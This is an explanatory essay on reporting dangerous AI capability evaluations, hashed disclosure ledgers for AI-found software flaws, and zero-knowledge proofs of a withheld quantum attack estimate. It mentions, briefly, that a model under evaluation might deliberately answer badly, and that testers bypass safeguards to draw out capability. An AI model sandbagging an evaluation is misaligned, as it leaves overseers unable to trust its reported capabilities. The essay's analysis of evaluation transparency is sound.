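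The right time limit depends on whether anyone can remove the danger. Companies could update their screening software, and an antitoxin could make a new toxin less of a threat. No comparable fix exists for a list of mutations, although vaccines and drugs might reduce the risk over many years. The invented virus evaluation contains both kinds of material. The developer can fix the safeguards and then publish the prompt that got past them, so a deadline makes sense for the prompt. But the developer can't remove the danger from a correct virus-culture transcript, so the transcript needs reviews at fixed intervals, perhaps every two years, in which someone other than the developer decides whether to keep withholding it.

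Non-disclosure agreements must also let a reader who finds that the panel misjudged the transcripts announce that conclusion without the developer's permission, even if the evidence stays secret. The agreement could give the custodian, say, 30 days to check the reader's statement for dangerous details, but no power to change its conclusion.

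## Reports on AI models' biological and chemical capabilities

AI developers write their own reports on whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and no journal editor or biosecurity board tells them what to remove. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a detailed standard for what these reports should contain. Eight researchers wrote it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and non-profits. It covers benchmarks and requires developers to put all the information in one document. Its grades reflect only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can receive full marks if the developer describes it clearly.

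### What STREAM requires

The 28 criteria fall into six groups:

| Subject | Criteria | What the developer should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 3 | Who might misuse the model and how, which scores would count as evidence of danger or safety, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test content and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the source of the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
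| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the methods testers used to get the model's best performance |
| Results | 3 | Typical or best scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baselines | 5 | How well human experts did and with what time and tools, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time the safety team had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

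A developer gets one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting only its minimum. The standard's creators consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets all 28 criteria.

Several of STREAM's criteria make selective reporting harder. Under them, the developer in the invented virus evaluation would normally publish the number of runs (five), the average score (57.8) and the best score (71). The average describes the model's usual performance, but the best score matters because a criminal may need only one good answer.

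The developer should also state which results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it recorded these criteria publicly or with a credible outsider before testing. In one of the standard's sample texts, a fictional company sends the British and American government institutes a list of five conditions, any three of which would raise the model's risk level. A salted hash of that list in a public log would let everyone else check the date too.

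Readers need to know which safeguards were active because a model that refuses to answer can appear less capable than it is. For this reason, testers often use a version without safety training, but that version isn't always more capable. OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, so testing both versions is worthwhile.

### Details too sensitive to publish

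Under the standard, a developer may leave out details that could threaten national security, reveal proprietary methods or otherwise be inappropriate to publish. It loses no marks if it gives those details to an independent party, says so in the report and includes that party's statement about them. For example, the developer could withhold its methods for bypassing the model's safeguards. A government institute that had read the methods would state publicly whether the testers had made a serious attempt.

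STREAM also includes a sample redacted test question about modifying a pathogen. The sample hides the pathogen's name and the genetic changes, but shows that the answer contained four hidden laboratory steps totaling about 600 words and that the question was of roughly average difficulty. Readers learn how demanding the test was and how much is missing, without learning how to carry out the work.

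AI companies have their own, more cautious policy. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, divides information into three tiers. The public gets the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, may also see full threat scenarios, detailed methods and the detailed interpretation of results. The third and most restricted tier includes private test questions, vulnerabilities and training data. The Forum publishes its own papers on this subject only after experts in the field review them, according to its *AI-Bio Workstream*.

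The two policies agree on a lot, including redacted sample questions, but the Forum does not ask a developer to publish a statement from anyone who has seen the withheld material. The public may therefore never learn who read the detailed results or whether they agreed with the conclusion. STREAM is better on this point, but its procedure does not commit the developer to one version of the withheld text, so a developer could show an institute one version and later give investigators another. The institute could prevent this by publishing a salted hash of the file it read.

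Government institutes are the standard's usual example of an independent party. Anthropic tried a less independent reviewer for its risk report of August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave a copy of its Claude Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft for misleading statements, omissions and needless redactions. The model took 24 minutes, and its review began with a disclosure that a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's work. This could catch mistakes with little effort, and few outsiders would get such broad access. But the review can't replace a statement from an independent party, because Anthropic trained the reviewer and chose what it could read.

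### One test in a 2026 system card

In its 2026 system card, or model report, for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concludes that the model has reached the first of two danger levels (CB-1), at which it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company judges "with some uncertainty" that the model has not reached the second level (CB-2), at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

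One of the tests behind that judgement is a task in modelling and designing sequences of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Checking it against some of STREAM's requirements gives a mixed result:

| What a reader needs | In the system card | Could danger explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion about risk | Public | No gap |
| Time for human participants | Public: no more than two to three hours | No gap |
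| The model's resources | Public: two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens | No gap |
| How testers drew out the model's best work | Summarised | Partly |
| Scores with a larger token budget | Missing | Hardly |
| An outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence | Missing | No |

The token budget matters because models often do better on hard problems when they can use more tokens. If this model needed more tokens to do its best, the test underestimated it. A million tokens cost about $50 at the price of the related model Claude Fable 5.1, while two or three hours of a specialist's time cost several hundred dollars. A score at ten million tokens would not help a criminal, so Anthropic probably didn't withhold one as a hazard. But readers can't tell whether the company skipped that test or ran it and left out the result. The standard would require a developer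 that hasn't tried other conditions to say so.

An outside assessment could also be public without revealing anything dangerous. Anthropic already had a way to arrange one, since it gave outside evaluators a near-final version of the model to test for some other risks, such as those from models acting on their own.

Outsiders often can't repeat the biological tests. Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. According to an Anthropic post about its safeguards, the company released an earlier model, Fable 5, to the public with almost all biology questions blocked. An independent researcher testing Fable 5 with an ordinary account would have measured mostly refusals. The block protects the public but also makes it harder to check what Anthropic reports about the model.

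Developers could make gaps easier to interpret by giving a reason for each one. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) has a single notice that lists three kinds of material in the unredacted version: proprietary information, information that could help attackers and preliminary analysis. Readers can't tell from this notice which kind is missing from a particular gap. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) is clearer about one omission. It leaves out results for abilities outside biology because the model performed much like GPT-5.5 in those areas. Readers can look up the earlier model's results and decide whether they accept that reason.

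Anthropic handles later changes well in its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, where a dated changelog tells readers that it revised the section on a virology test. Because Anthropic controls the file, readers must trust it to record changes honestly, which an outside log would not require.

### Private test sets

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives two main reasons why developers keep test questions private. Publication could reveal dangerous information, and a future model could learn the answers during training. Both reasons apply to the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. SecureBio, the non-profit that created the test, does not publish the full set of questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all used versions of it, and SecureBio also runs models on it. Other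 researchers have to ask SecureBio for access.

A score on this test is hard to interpret without knowing the answer format. When OpenAI used questions with one correct option each, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested them in its recommended format, in which a model must find every correct option without knowing how many there are, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden a real improvement in a dangerous ability.

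Multiple-choice questions are much harder to guess when more than one option can be correct. With five options and one correct answer, a random guess is right 20% of the time. If any number of the five can be correct, there are 31 possible answers (excluding "none"), and a random guess is right about 3% of the time.

The exact version of a private test also matters when comparing scores. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google DeepMind used an early version whose questions differed slightly from the final set. An outsider can compare a developer's score with SecureBio's if both used the same format and questions, but can't check the answer key or look for faulty questions. SecureBio could make the comparison more reliable by publishing a salted hash of each version, which developers would quote beside their scores. An auditor with access to the test could then confirm that two models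 had been given the same version, though the hash would not show that the questions were good.

Outsiders know even less about some tests that companies report. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons and the steps in making them, but its report included no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan. Readers could still use the number of questions to estimate the margin of error. For a score of 50% on 33 questions, it is about 17 points either way, so a modest difference between two models could easily be chance.

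SecureBio's independence also has limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight companies by a non-profit concerned with AI risk, lists long virology tasks that Anthropic developed with SecureBio. A test supplier can still check a company's scores honestly, but readers should know about the working relationship.

### Hashed answer keys

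Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed a benchmark that anyone could use without seeing the answers. Experts first write questions with short, exact answers. They hash each answer together with its question, using a function designed to be slow:

published value = SlowHash(question || answer)

The experts send the questions and hashes to an auditor but keep the answers. The auditor passes each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer the ones they can, hash those answers the same way and send back the hashes. The auditor keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes match. The auditor then publishes the questions and hashes without having seen any answers. To test a model, a developer hashes the model's answers and counts how many match the published hashes.

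The question acts as a salt, which prevents an attacker from preparing one table of hashes to use on the whole benchmark. But this salt is public, unlike the secret salt in a commitment, so an attacker can still guess the answer to any one question. The protection comes from the slow hash. Bricman gives an example with settings that take about a minute per guess on one processor core of an ordinary computer. At that speed, trying every possible answer would take:

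| Possible answers | One core | 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes or no) | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1 minute |
| 100,000 | 69 days | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 billion | 1,900 years | 1.9 years |

The method therefore protects only obscure answers. If the answer is one of 100,000 chemical names, someone who rents a thousand cores can find it in an afternoon. Multiple-choice answers are even easier to find, since testing 31 combinations takes about half an hour on a single core. An attacker can also ask an AI model for its most likely answers and try those first. If the correct one is among the first hundred, the search takes less than two hours on one core. Bricman fairly replies that the model must then have known something already, but the hash still lets the attacker confirm which guess is correct.

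Answers also have to match exactly. "Formaldehyde" and "methanal" name the same chemical but have unrelated hashes, so the experts must agree on a naming rule. No such rule could work for a page of laboratory advice, because two correct versions would almost never use the same words. Many of the most informative biological tests require long written answers like this.

The questions can be hazardous because they show attackers which topics experts worry about. Bricman suggests adding harmless questions as false leads, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90% while getting every sensitive question wrong. He also considers encrypting later questions with a key made from the answers to earlier ones, which would leave the first group unencrypted.

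A developer can also lie about its score, and a model might deliberately answer badly. Bricman hoped zero-knowledge proofs would eventually solve the first problem. Nobody can recall published hashes, and their contents become easier to guess as computers improve, whereas SecureBio can stop sharing a private test if it turns out to be dangerous.

The three company reports that Reed and colleagues examined in 2025 all used conventional public or private tests rather than hashed answers. Hashing might still suit a narrow set of questions with long, exact answers, such as chemical structures written in a standard notation.

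### Whether the reports support their conclusions

Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, but all three failed to meet the same seven of the 23 criteria the researchers counted. The researchers found no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete statement of what would have changed a conclusion.

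Concern about hazards could explain some of these gaps, but not the missing human scores in the Gemini report, because those scores were already public. Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts from published papers. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

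Other companies published much less. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found more than ten chemical and biological evaluations in the report on Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1. Critics focus on the companies that publish enough to examine, so a company that publishes nothing can avoid most criticism.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn by working in a laboratory, and that poor benchmarks may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. Better reporting would help readers find and challenge a mistaken assumption about how hard such work is, though it would not correct the assumption itself.

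METR (2026) made the same complaint about a danger outside biology, judging that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the automation of AI research.

Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams before publication and considered any objections. The companies' own statements also answer part of the criticism, though they were not written as replies. OpenAI acknowledged in its o3 report that evaluations give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. Anthropic describes its stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out through testing that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. This is a good answer when a company adds safeguards, which don't require proof that a model is dangerous, but a weaker one when the company concludes that a model falls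 below a threshold. Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and outside review is most useful for close decisions like that one.

### What the British and American institutes publish

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are obvious candidates to provide such a review, and STREAM names both in its sample texts. Not all of their own publications name the models tested. In May 2024, the UK institute reported that several models had answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training, but it identified the models only by colours. In December 2024, it and CAISI's predecessor published a joint evaluation that named the model, o1, and included biological tasks. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek also named the models, but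 it focused on general performance, cost, security and censorship rather than biological weapons.

Hiding a model's name makes it harder for a criminal to choose the most useful model, but it also prevents readers from comparing an institute's result with the developer's claim. The institute could publish a salted hash of the full result at the start and keep the name private for a few months while the developer improves its safeguards.

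## Anthropic's vulnerability ledger: hashes first, details later

In May 2026, Anthropic opened a public ledger of security flaws that its models had found in other people's software. Each entry begins as a hash and a date, and the details follow once the software's maintainers have had time to fix the flaw. With more than 7,000 entries, the ledger is a large practical test of committing to dangerous findings before publishing them. Outsiders have noticed several faults in it.

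Unlike instructions for growing a virus, a software flaw stops being dangerous once users have installed a fix. Security researchers have therefore argued less about whether to publish flaws than about how long to wait.

### Deadlines for publishing a flaw

A researcher who announces a software flaw publicly warns attackers as well as users. Telling only the company that makes the software is safer, but the company may do nothing. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the company first and the public later, normally by a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and companies, has long published flaws 45 days after first contacting the company, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days.

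From 2021, if a company met the 90-day deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the fix to give users time to install it. A flaw fixed on day 47 became public on day 77, and one fixed on day 89 became public on day 119. The team dropped this delay on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would publish every flaw on day 90, fixed or not. The 90-day period will shrink to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

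The main reason is AI. Attackers can use language models to work out the flaw from a patch almost immediately, so withholding the details after a patch hides very little. Other people are also more likely to find the same flaw during the waiting period. If the chance of that were 1% a day, for example, a flaw would have a 74% chance of still being private after 30 days, but only 40% after 90.

Project Zero also has too many reports to negotiate over each one. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and under the old policy it had to agree with each company on whether a flaw was fixed. Now the publication date depends only on the report date. Companies warned that suddenly cutting the time between the two would expose their users, and that a company with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying, so the team is shortening that time in stages.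 It publishes after seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. It can also delay publication to prevent very widespread harm, but according to Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it has done so only five times in 12 years.

### Announcing a flaw without describing it

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of making it. The announcement names the company and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). For example, an entry in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The announcements are mainly for companies that build products from other companies' parts. A chipmaker may fix its own code months before phone makers add the fix to their phones, and phone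 makers who see an early notice know to ask for it.

Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". That description is reasonable for a product as large as macOS, where everyone assumes there are flaws to find. But for a small program of a few thousand lines, an attacker could learn from the same notice where to point an AI model, which is an example of Bostrom's attention hazard.

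Many flaws also receive a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, such as CVE-2026-4747, so that everyone can refer to them by the same name. An authorised organisation can reserve a number before the details are public, and anyone who looks it up at that stage sees only that it is "reserved". The record becomes "published" when the organisation adds a description, or "rejected" if, for instance, the report turns out to be a duplicate. A rejected number stays on the list with that label, and nobody may reuse it for another flaw.

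Rejection works much like a withdrawal notice. But unlike a hash, a reserved number doesn't commit anyone to particular content, because the organisation can write the description later.

### The claims of April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at breaking into computers for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave roughly 50 organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, it turned flaws in Firefox into working attacks 181 times, whereas an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

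The team described a few patched flaws in detail, including a 27-year-old flaw that let attackers crash computers running the OpenBSD operating system. Over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so the team withheld their details.

Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". They wanted to know how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. Anthropic had said its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. But those 198 were a small part of the thousands Anthropic claimed, and a model can rate real flaws correctly and still raise false alarms. Schneier and Lie added that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, public models.

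Carlini and colleagues had expected this objection. They acknowledged that their claims were hard to verify and published hashes of 15 documents, including two attacks on web browsers and a way to bypass a phone's lock screen. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, which allows 90 days for a fix and 45 more. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August.

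Fifteen documents are few compared with thousands of flaws, and Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the files could be empty. The hashes would let Anthropic prove later what it had in April, but they gave sceptics nothing to assess at the time.

### What an entry shows at each stage

The ledger opened on 22 May and uses the same method for a much larger set of findings. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded 1,611 entries the next day. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, also pointed out that Anthropic's page uses "disclosed" to mean reported to the software's maintainers, though readers could easily take it to mean published.

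Anthropic passes some findings to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce the flaw and writes a report if it is real. But it sends most of its reports to maintainers directly, without this check. According to Anthropic (2026), the public entry becomes more detailed as the finding moves through the process:

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainers know | A SHA-3-512 hash and a commitment date |
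| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project, the type of flaw and the finding's identifier |
| Withdrawn before publication | The hash and commitment date, struck through and marked as withdrawn |

On 2 November, the newest entry had the date 1 November, a hash beginning 7a7d464d009b and the status "pre-disclosure". Below it were nine entries from 31 October that had reached the next stage. The model and an outside firm had both rated each of these flaws as high in severity. An attacker could learn from the entries only that nine serious flaws existed somewhere in a large body of open-source software, which is of little use. Project Zero reveals more at this stage because it names the product. Anthropic's caution means that companies using the affected software get no early warning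 from the ledger.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents of each hashed file, which include the project, the code version, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a separate hash of the program that demonstrates the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes a finding, anyone can download the file, hash it and compare the result with the ledger.

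Anthropic's rules for correcting entries are good. An incorrect advisory number stays visible with a line through it, and an incorrect patch date stays in the entry's history as a correction. A finding withdrawn after publication keeps its text, along with the withdrawal date and, if Anthropic recorded one, the reason. When three of the totals fell between the October and November updates, Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting many reports that turned out to be duplicates of its other findings.

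Published text can disappear only if Anthropic reverses the publication, in which case it removes the report and the file behind the hash but keeps the hash and identifiers. This would be useful if it released a dangerous report by mistake, but anyone who had already downloaded the file could still prove that it was genuine.

### Thousands of reports and few patches

A copy of the first version of the page preserves the figures that Anthropic (2026) gave on 22 May. The candidates in the first row are all the findings the models flagged, before anyone checked them.

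| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The 94.2% partly answers Schneier and Lie's question about false alarms, but the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates. Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious, so the rate for the rest could be quite different. The figure also counts flaws that others had already reported or that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. It doesn't cover the 3,225 direct reports, which make up 63% of the total and which Anthropic warns may contain false positives. In May, Anthropic said it sent such reports at the maintainers' request,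 but by November it described requests as only one of the reasons.

The model's severity ratings need similar care, especially when it rates a flaw as critical. Outside firms gave the same rating as the model for 88% of 1,868 findings, close to the 89% in April, but they agreed with only 170 of its 302 critical ratings, or 56%.

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May. In between, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch would take nearly four years to fix. The real backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are wrong and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without Anthropic noticing. Even so, most of these flaws will not have a patch within 90 days of the report, let alone 30.

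A disclosure deadline works well when a company could fix a flaw but has other priorities. It works less well for a handful of volunteers with hundreds of reports, because they can't fix flaws any faster, and publication gives attackers a description of a flaw that users can't yet patch. Keeping the flaw secret is also risky, because an attacker could find it independently. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), the security analyst Patrick Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people had presumably found at least some of those flaws first.

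Anthropic has already missed its own deadlines. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity counted ten findings that were past the 90-day limit but still secret on 9 June, and another 168 that would reach it within 30 days. Because the ledger is public and dated, Garrity could count the late entries without knowing what was in them, which is an advantage over a private list.

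Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) acknowledges that some high- and critical-severity flaws are overdue and gives their maintainers 30 more days before publication. For reports made from 1 January 2027, the company is cutting the deadline to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others. Its reasons, much the same as Project Zero's, are that models can help write fixes and that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

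The two policies differ on when to publish details after a patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If a maintainer fixed a serious flaw on day 20, Anthropic would normally publish the details around day 50. Under the rule Project Zero plans for 2028, it would publish them on day 30. Project Zero's view is more convincing where attackers can read the patch, as they can in open-source software, though Anthropic's delay may still protect people from attackers who lack the best models.

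Anthropic also allows 14-day extensions for maintainers who are making progress, and longer delays in exceptional cases. This flexibility is humane, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell a missed deadline from an agreed extension. Publicly noting each extension, without naming the project, would solve this.

More help for maintainers would probably do more good than a new deadline. In June, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a shared security team for important open-source projects, with about 20 founding members, including Anthropic and Google, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

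### What the commitment dates prove

Anthropic computes the hashes, writes the dates and hosts the ledger. In the first version of the page, Anthropic said the ledger let readers prove a finding's "existence and commitment date" without seeing its content. The November version omits this claim, and Anthropic now warns that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it.

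The warning is honest, but it removes much of the value of the dates. Suppose a rival publishes a flaw on 10 August, and Anthropic's next update, on 26 August, includes a hash with a commitment date of 1 August. When Anthropic later reveals that the hash refers to the same flaw, readers can't tell whether it found the flaw first or added the entry after reading about it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has backdated an entry, but a commitment is supposed to rule that out.

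Infrequent updates make the problem worse. Anthropic once stated in its *Disclosure ledger* that it published a hash "immediately" after an outside firm validated a finding. But Garrity found that Anthropic did not update the ledger between its launch in May and late August, when the company added a large batch. Garrity also found that the dates on which findings supposedly became public did not match the dates they appeared in the ledger.

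Each version of the page has a checksum, a hash of all the data behind it. Someone who saved the checksum on 2 November could use it to detect any later change to that version. But Anthropic publishes the checksum on the page itself, so someone who first visits in 2028 has to trust Anthropic not to have replaced the original checksum. The company does not mention any outside timestamp or witnesses.

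Anthropic could add an outside timestamp at little expense. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), a proposed internet standard, describes how to put a hash into a public ledger that the log's operator doesn't control. Anthropic could combine all the new hashes in a hash tree and timestamp only the root, so even an update with a thousand findings would need one timestamp. If it did this every day, readers could detect any commitment date that was backdated by more than about a day.

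Anthropic explains how to check a published finding against its hash, which takes a few seconds. No outsider seems to have published the results of such a check. Garrity's analyses concern the ledger's counts, dates and severity ratings. A short program could check every published finding after each update.

### Whether anyone could guess a finding

The fields Anthropic lists do not include a salt. This probably doesn't matter for most entries, because nobody could guess several paragraphs of technical description word for word. The identifier also adds a little protection. Its last eight characters appear to come from a set of 32, so if they are random, there are about 1.1 trillion (32^8) possible endings. An attacker who already knew the rest of the file could try them all in about 18 minutes at a billion guesses a second.

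Some entries may be easier to guess than others, because Anthropic records a field as empty if it doesn't know the contents when it computes the hash or chooses to leave them out. A file with no description or instructions would contain mostly short, predictable items, such as the project's name and the type of flaw. A random 32-byte salt in every file would protect these entries too, and Anthropic could publish it with the rest of the file when the window closed.

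Changing a document after the commitment is much harder than guessing one. Carlini and colleagues explained the security of their April hashes by the difficulty of working back from a hash to its document. That difficulty keeps the documents secret, but preventing later changes depends on the difficulty of finding two documents with the same hash. Finding such a pair would take around 2^112 attempts for the 224-bit hashes in the April announcement and around 2^256 for the ledger's 512-bit hashes. Neither is remotely practical, so the imprecise explanation doesn't weaken the commitments.

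### Withdrawn and missing findings

After the August update, Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries and 202 fixed ones, and doubted the 91.4% accuracy rate Anthropic was then reporting. He also cited the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used curl project. Of five findings from Mythos about curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

Five findings are too few to judge the model by, and the number of withdrawals is weak evidence of how often it was wrong. Anthropic withdraws an entry when a finding was wrong or already known, but also when somebody edits the file, since even a small edit produces a new hash and a new entry. If the finding was still secret, the public sees only the old hash and its date, and can't tell a false alarm from a corrected spelling mistake. A developer could exploit this by publishing hashes of many doubtful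 findings, disclosing the good ones and withdrawing the rest, and readers wouldn't know how many of the withdrawals were errors. A one-word reason for each withdrawal, such as "edited", "duplicate" or "invalid", would fix this without helping an attacker.

The ledger also can't show what Anthropic left out. It had 7,349 entries on 2 November, compared with 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic decides which findings to enter. In June, Garrity noticed that the ledger was missing CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that was one of the main examples in the April announcement. The November version includes it, but Garrity could notice the omission only because the flaw was already public.

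Garrity found other mismatches, for example between the 421 patched flaws in Anthropic's summary and the 202 in the ledger. He suspected that the ledger was "AI-assisted and under-reviewed". The mismatches may be partly because Anthropic counts a patch as soon as it knows about it but withholds the details until the disclosure window closes. In November its page named fewer than half of the 230 CVE records it counted. Readers can't check that explanation either, because the entries that would confirm it are still secret.

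The best evidence for the April claims is therefore the 629 patches. Maintainers wrote them for their own software and would have had little reason to if the flaws weren't real. Most of the code is public, so other experts can examine each flaw and its patch once they know where to look.

In the hypothetical virus evaluation, a developer could copy Anthropic's ledger, hash every run and publish the final score on time. But there would be no outside party, like a software maintainer, to confirm whether the virologists had judged the transcripts correctly.

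## Google's quantum attack estimate: proving a result without publishing it

The hashes in Anthropic's April announcement did little to persuade sceptics. In March 2026, Google's quantum computing researchers used stronger evidence, a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They announced a way to break a common kind of encryption with far fewer quantum computing resources than earlier methods, kept the details secret and published a proof that anyone could check immediately. Within three weeks, a security firm had forged a proof of an even better result. After two months, a researcher in France published a method about as good as Google's.

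### The estimate

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, encrypted messages, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin and Ethereum use a curve named secp256k1. Its points are pairs of numbers (x, y) for which y² and x³ + 7 leave the same remainder when divided by a particular 256-bit prime. A simple rule "adds" two points to give a third. A Bitcoin user picks a secret number k and adds together k copies of a fixed starting point G, using repeated doubling to do this quickly. The result, kG, is the public key. An ordinary computer using the best publicly known methods would need about 2^128 steps to recover k from kG.

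Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, could find k on a large enough quantum computer, but nobody has built one. Researchers measure the resources such an attack needs in logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is a unit of error-corrected memory made from hundreds of physical qubits, and Toffoli gates are operations that largely determine the running time. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports two designs. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Either would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of an earlier estimate of 9 million.

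Google's estimate allows 15 microseconds per gate, so 70 million gates would take about 18 minutes. Half of that work doesn't depend on the victim's public key. An attacker who did it in advance could find the private key about nine minutes after seeing the public one, and Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment. A thief could therefore sometimes redirect a payment before the network recorded it.

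### Why Google kept the circuits secret

Google's team had published its earlier circuits for attacking RSA, another common kind of encryption. Craig Gidney, who found the new method, had planned to publish it too. Gidney (2026) writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that other people questioned whether that was wise. He considers it possible but not likely that a quantum computer capable of the attack will appear within a few years. If one does, some companies, especially hardware makers, will not have replaced their cryptography in time, and a detailed circuit might help attackers more than defenders.

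Saying nothing was also risky, because people who believe that an attack needs 9 million qubits may postpone the replacement. But Babbush and Neven (2026) argue in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that an unsubstantiated estimate can itself amount to an attack on a cryptocurrency, whose value depends partly on public confidence. The proof was a compromise that would give defenders a number they could trust without giving attackers the circuit.

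### A small zero-knowledge proof

The toy chameleon hash for editing blockchains used g = 4, remainders after division by 23, and a secret x = 3, so that h = 4^3 = 18. Suppose the holder of x wants to show that she knows it without revealing it. A method devised by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr takes three messages:

1. She picks a random number, say 5, and sends t = 4^5, which is 12 modulo 23.
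2. The checker replies with a random challenge, say c = 4.
3. She sends s = 5 + 4 × 3 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11.

The checker tests whether g^s equals t × h^c. Here, 4^6 and 12 × 18^4 both equal 2 modulo 23, so the checker accepts.

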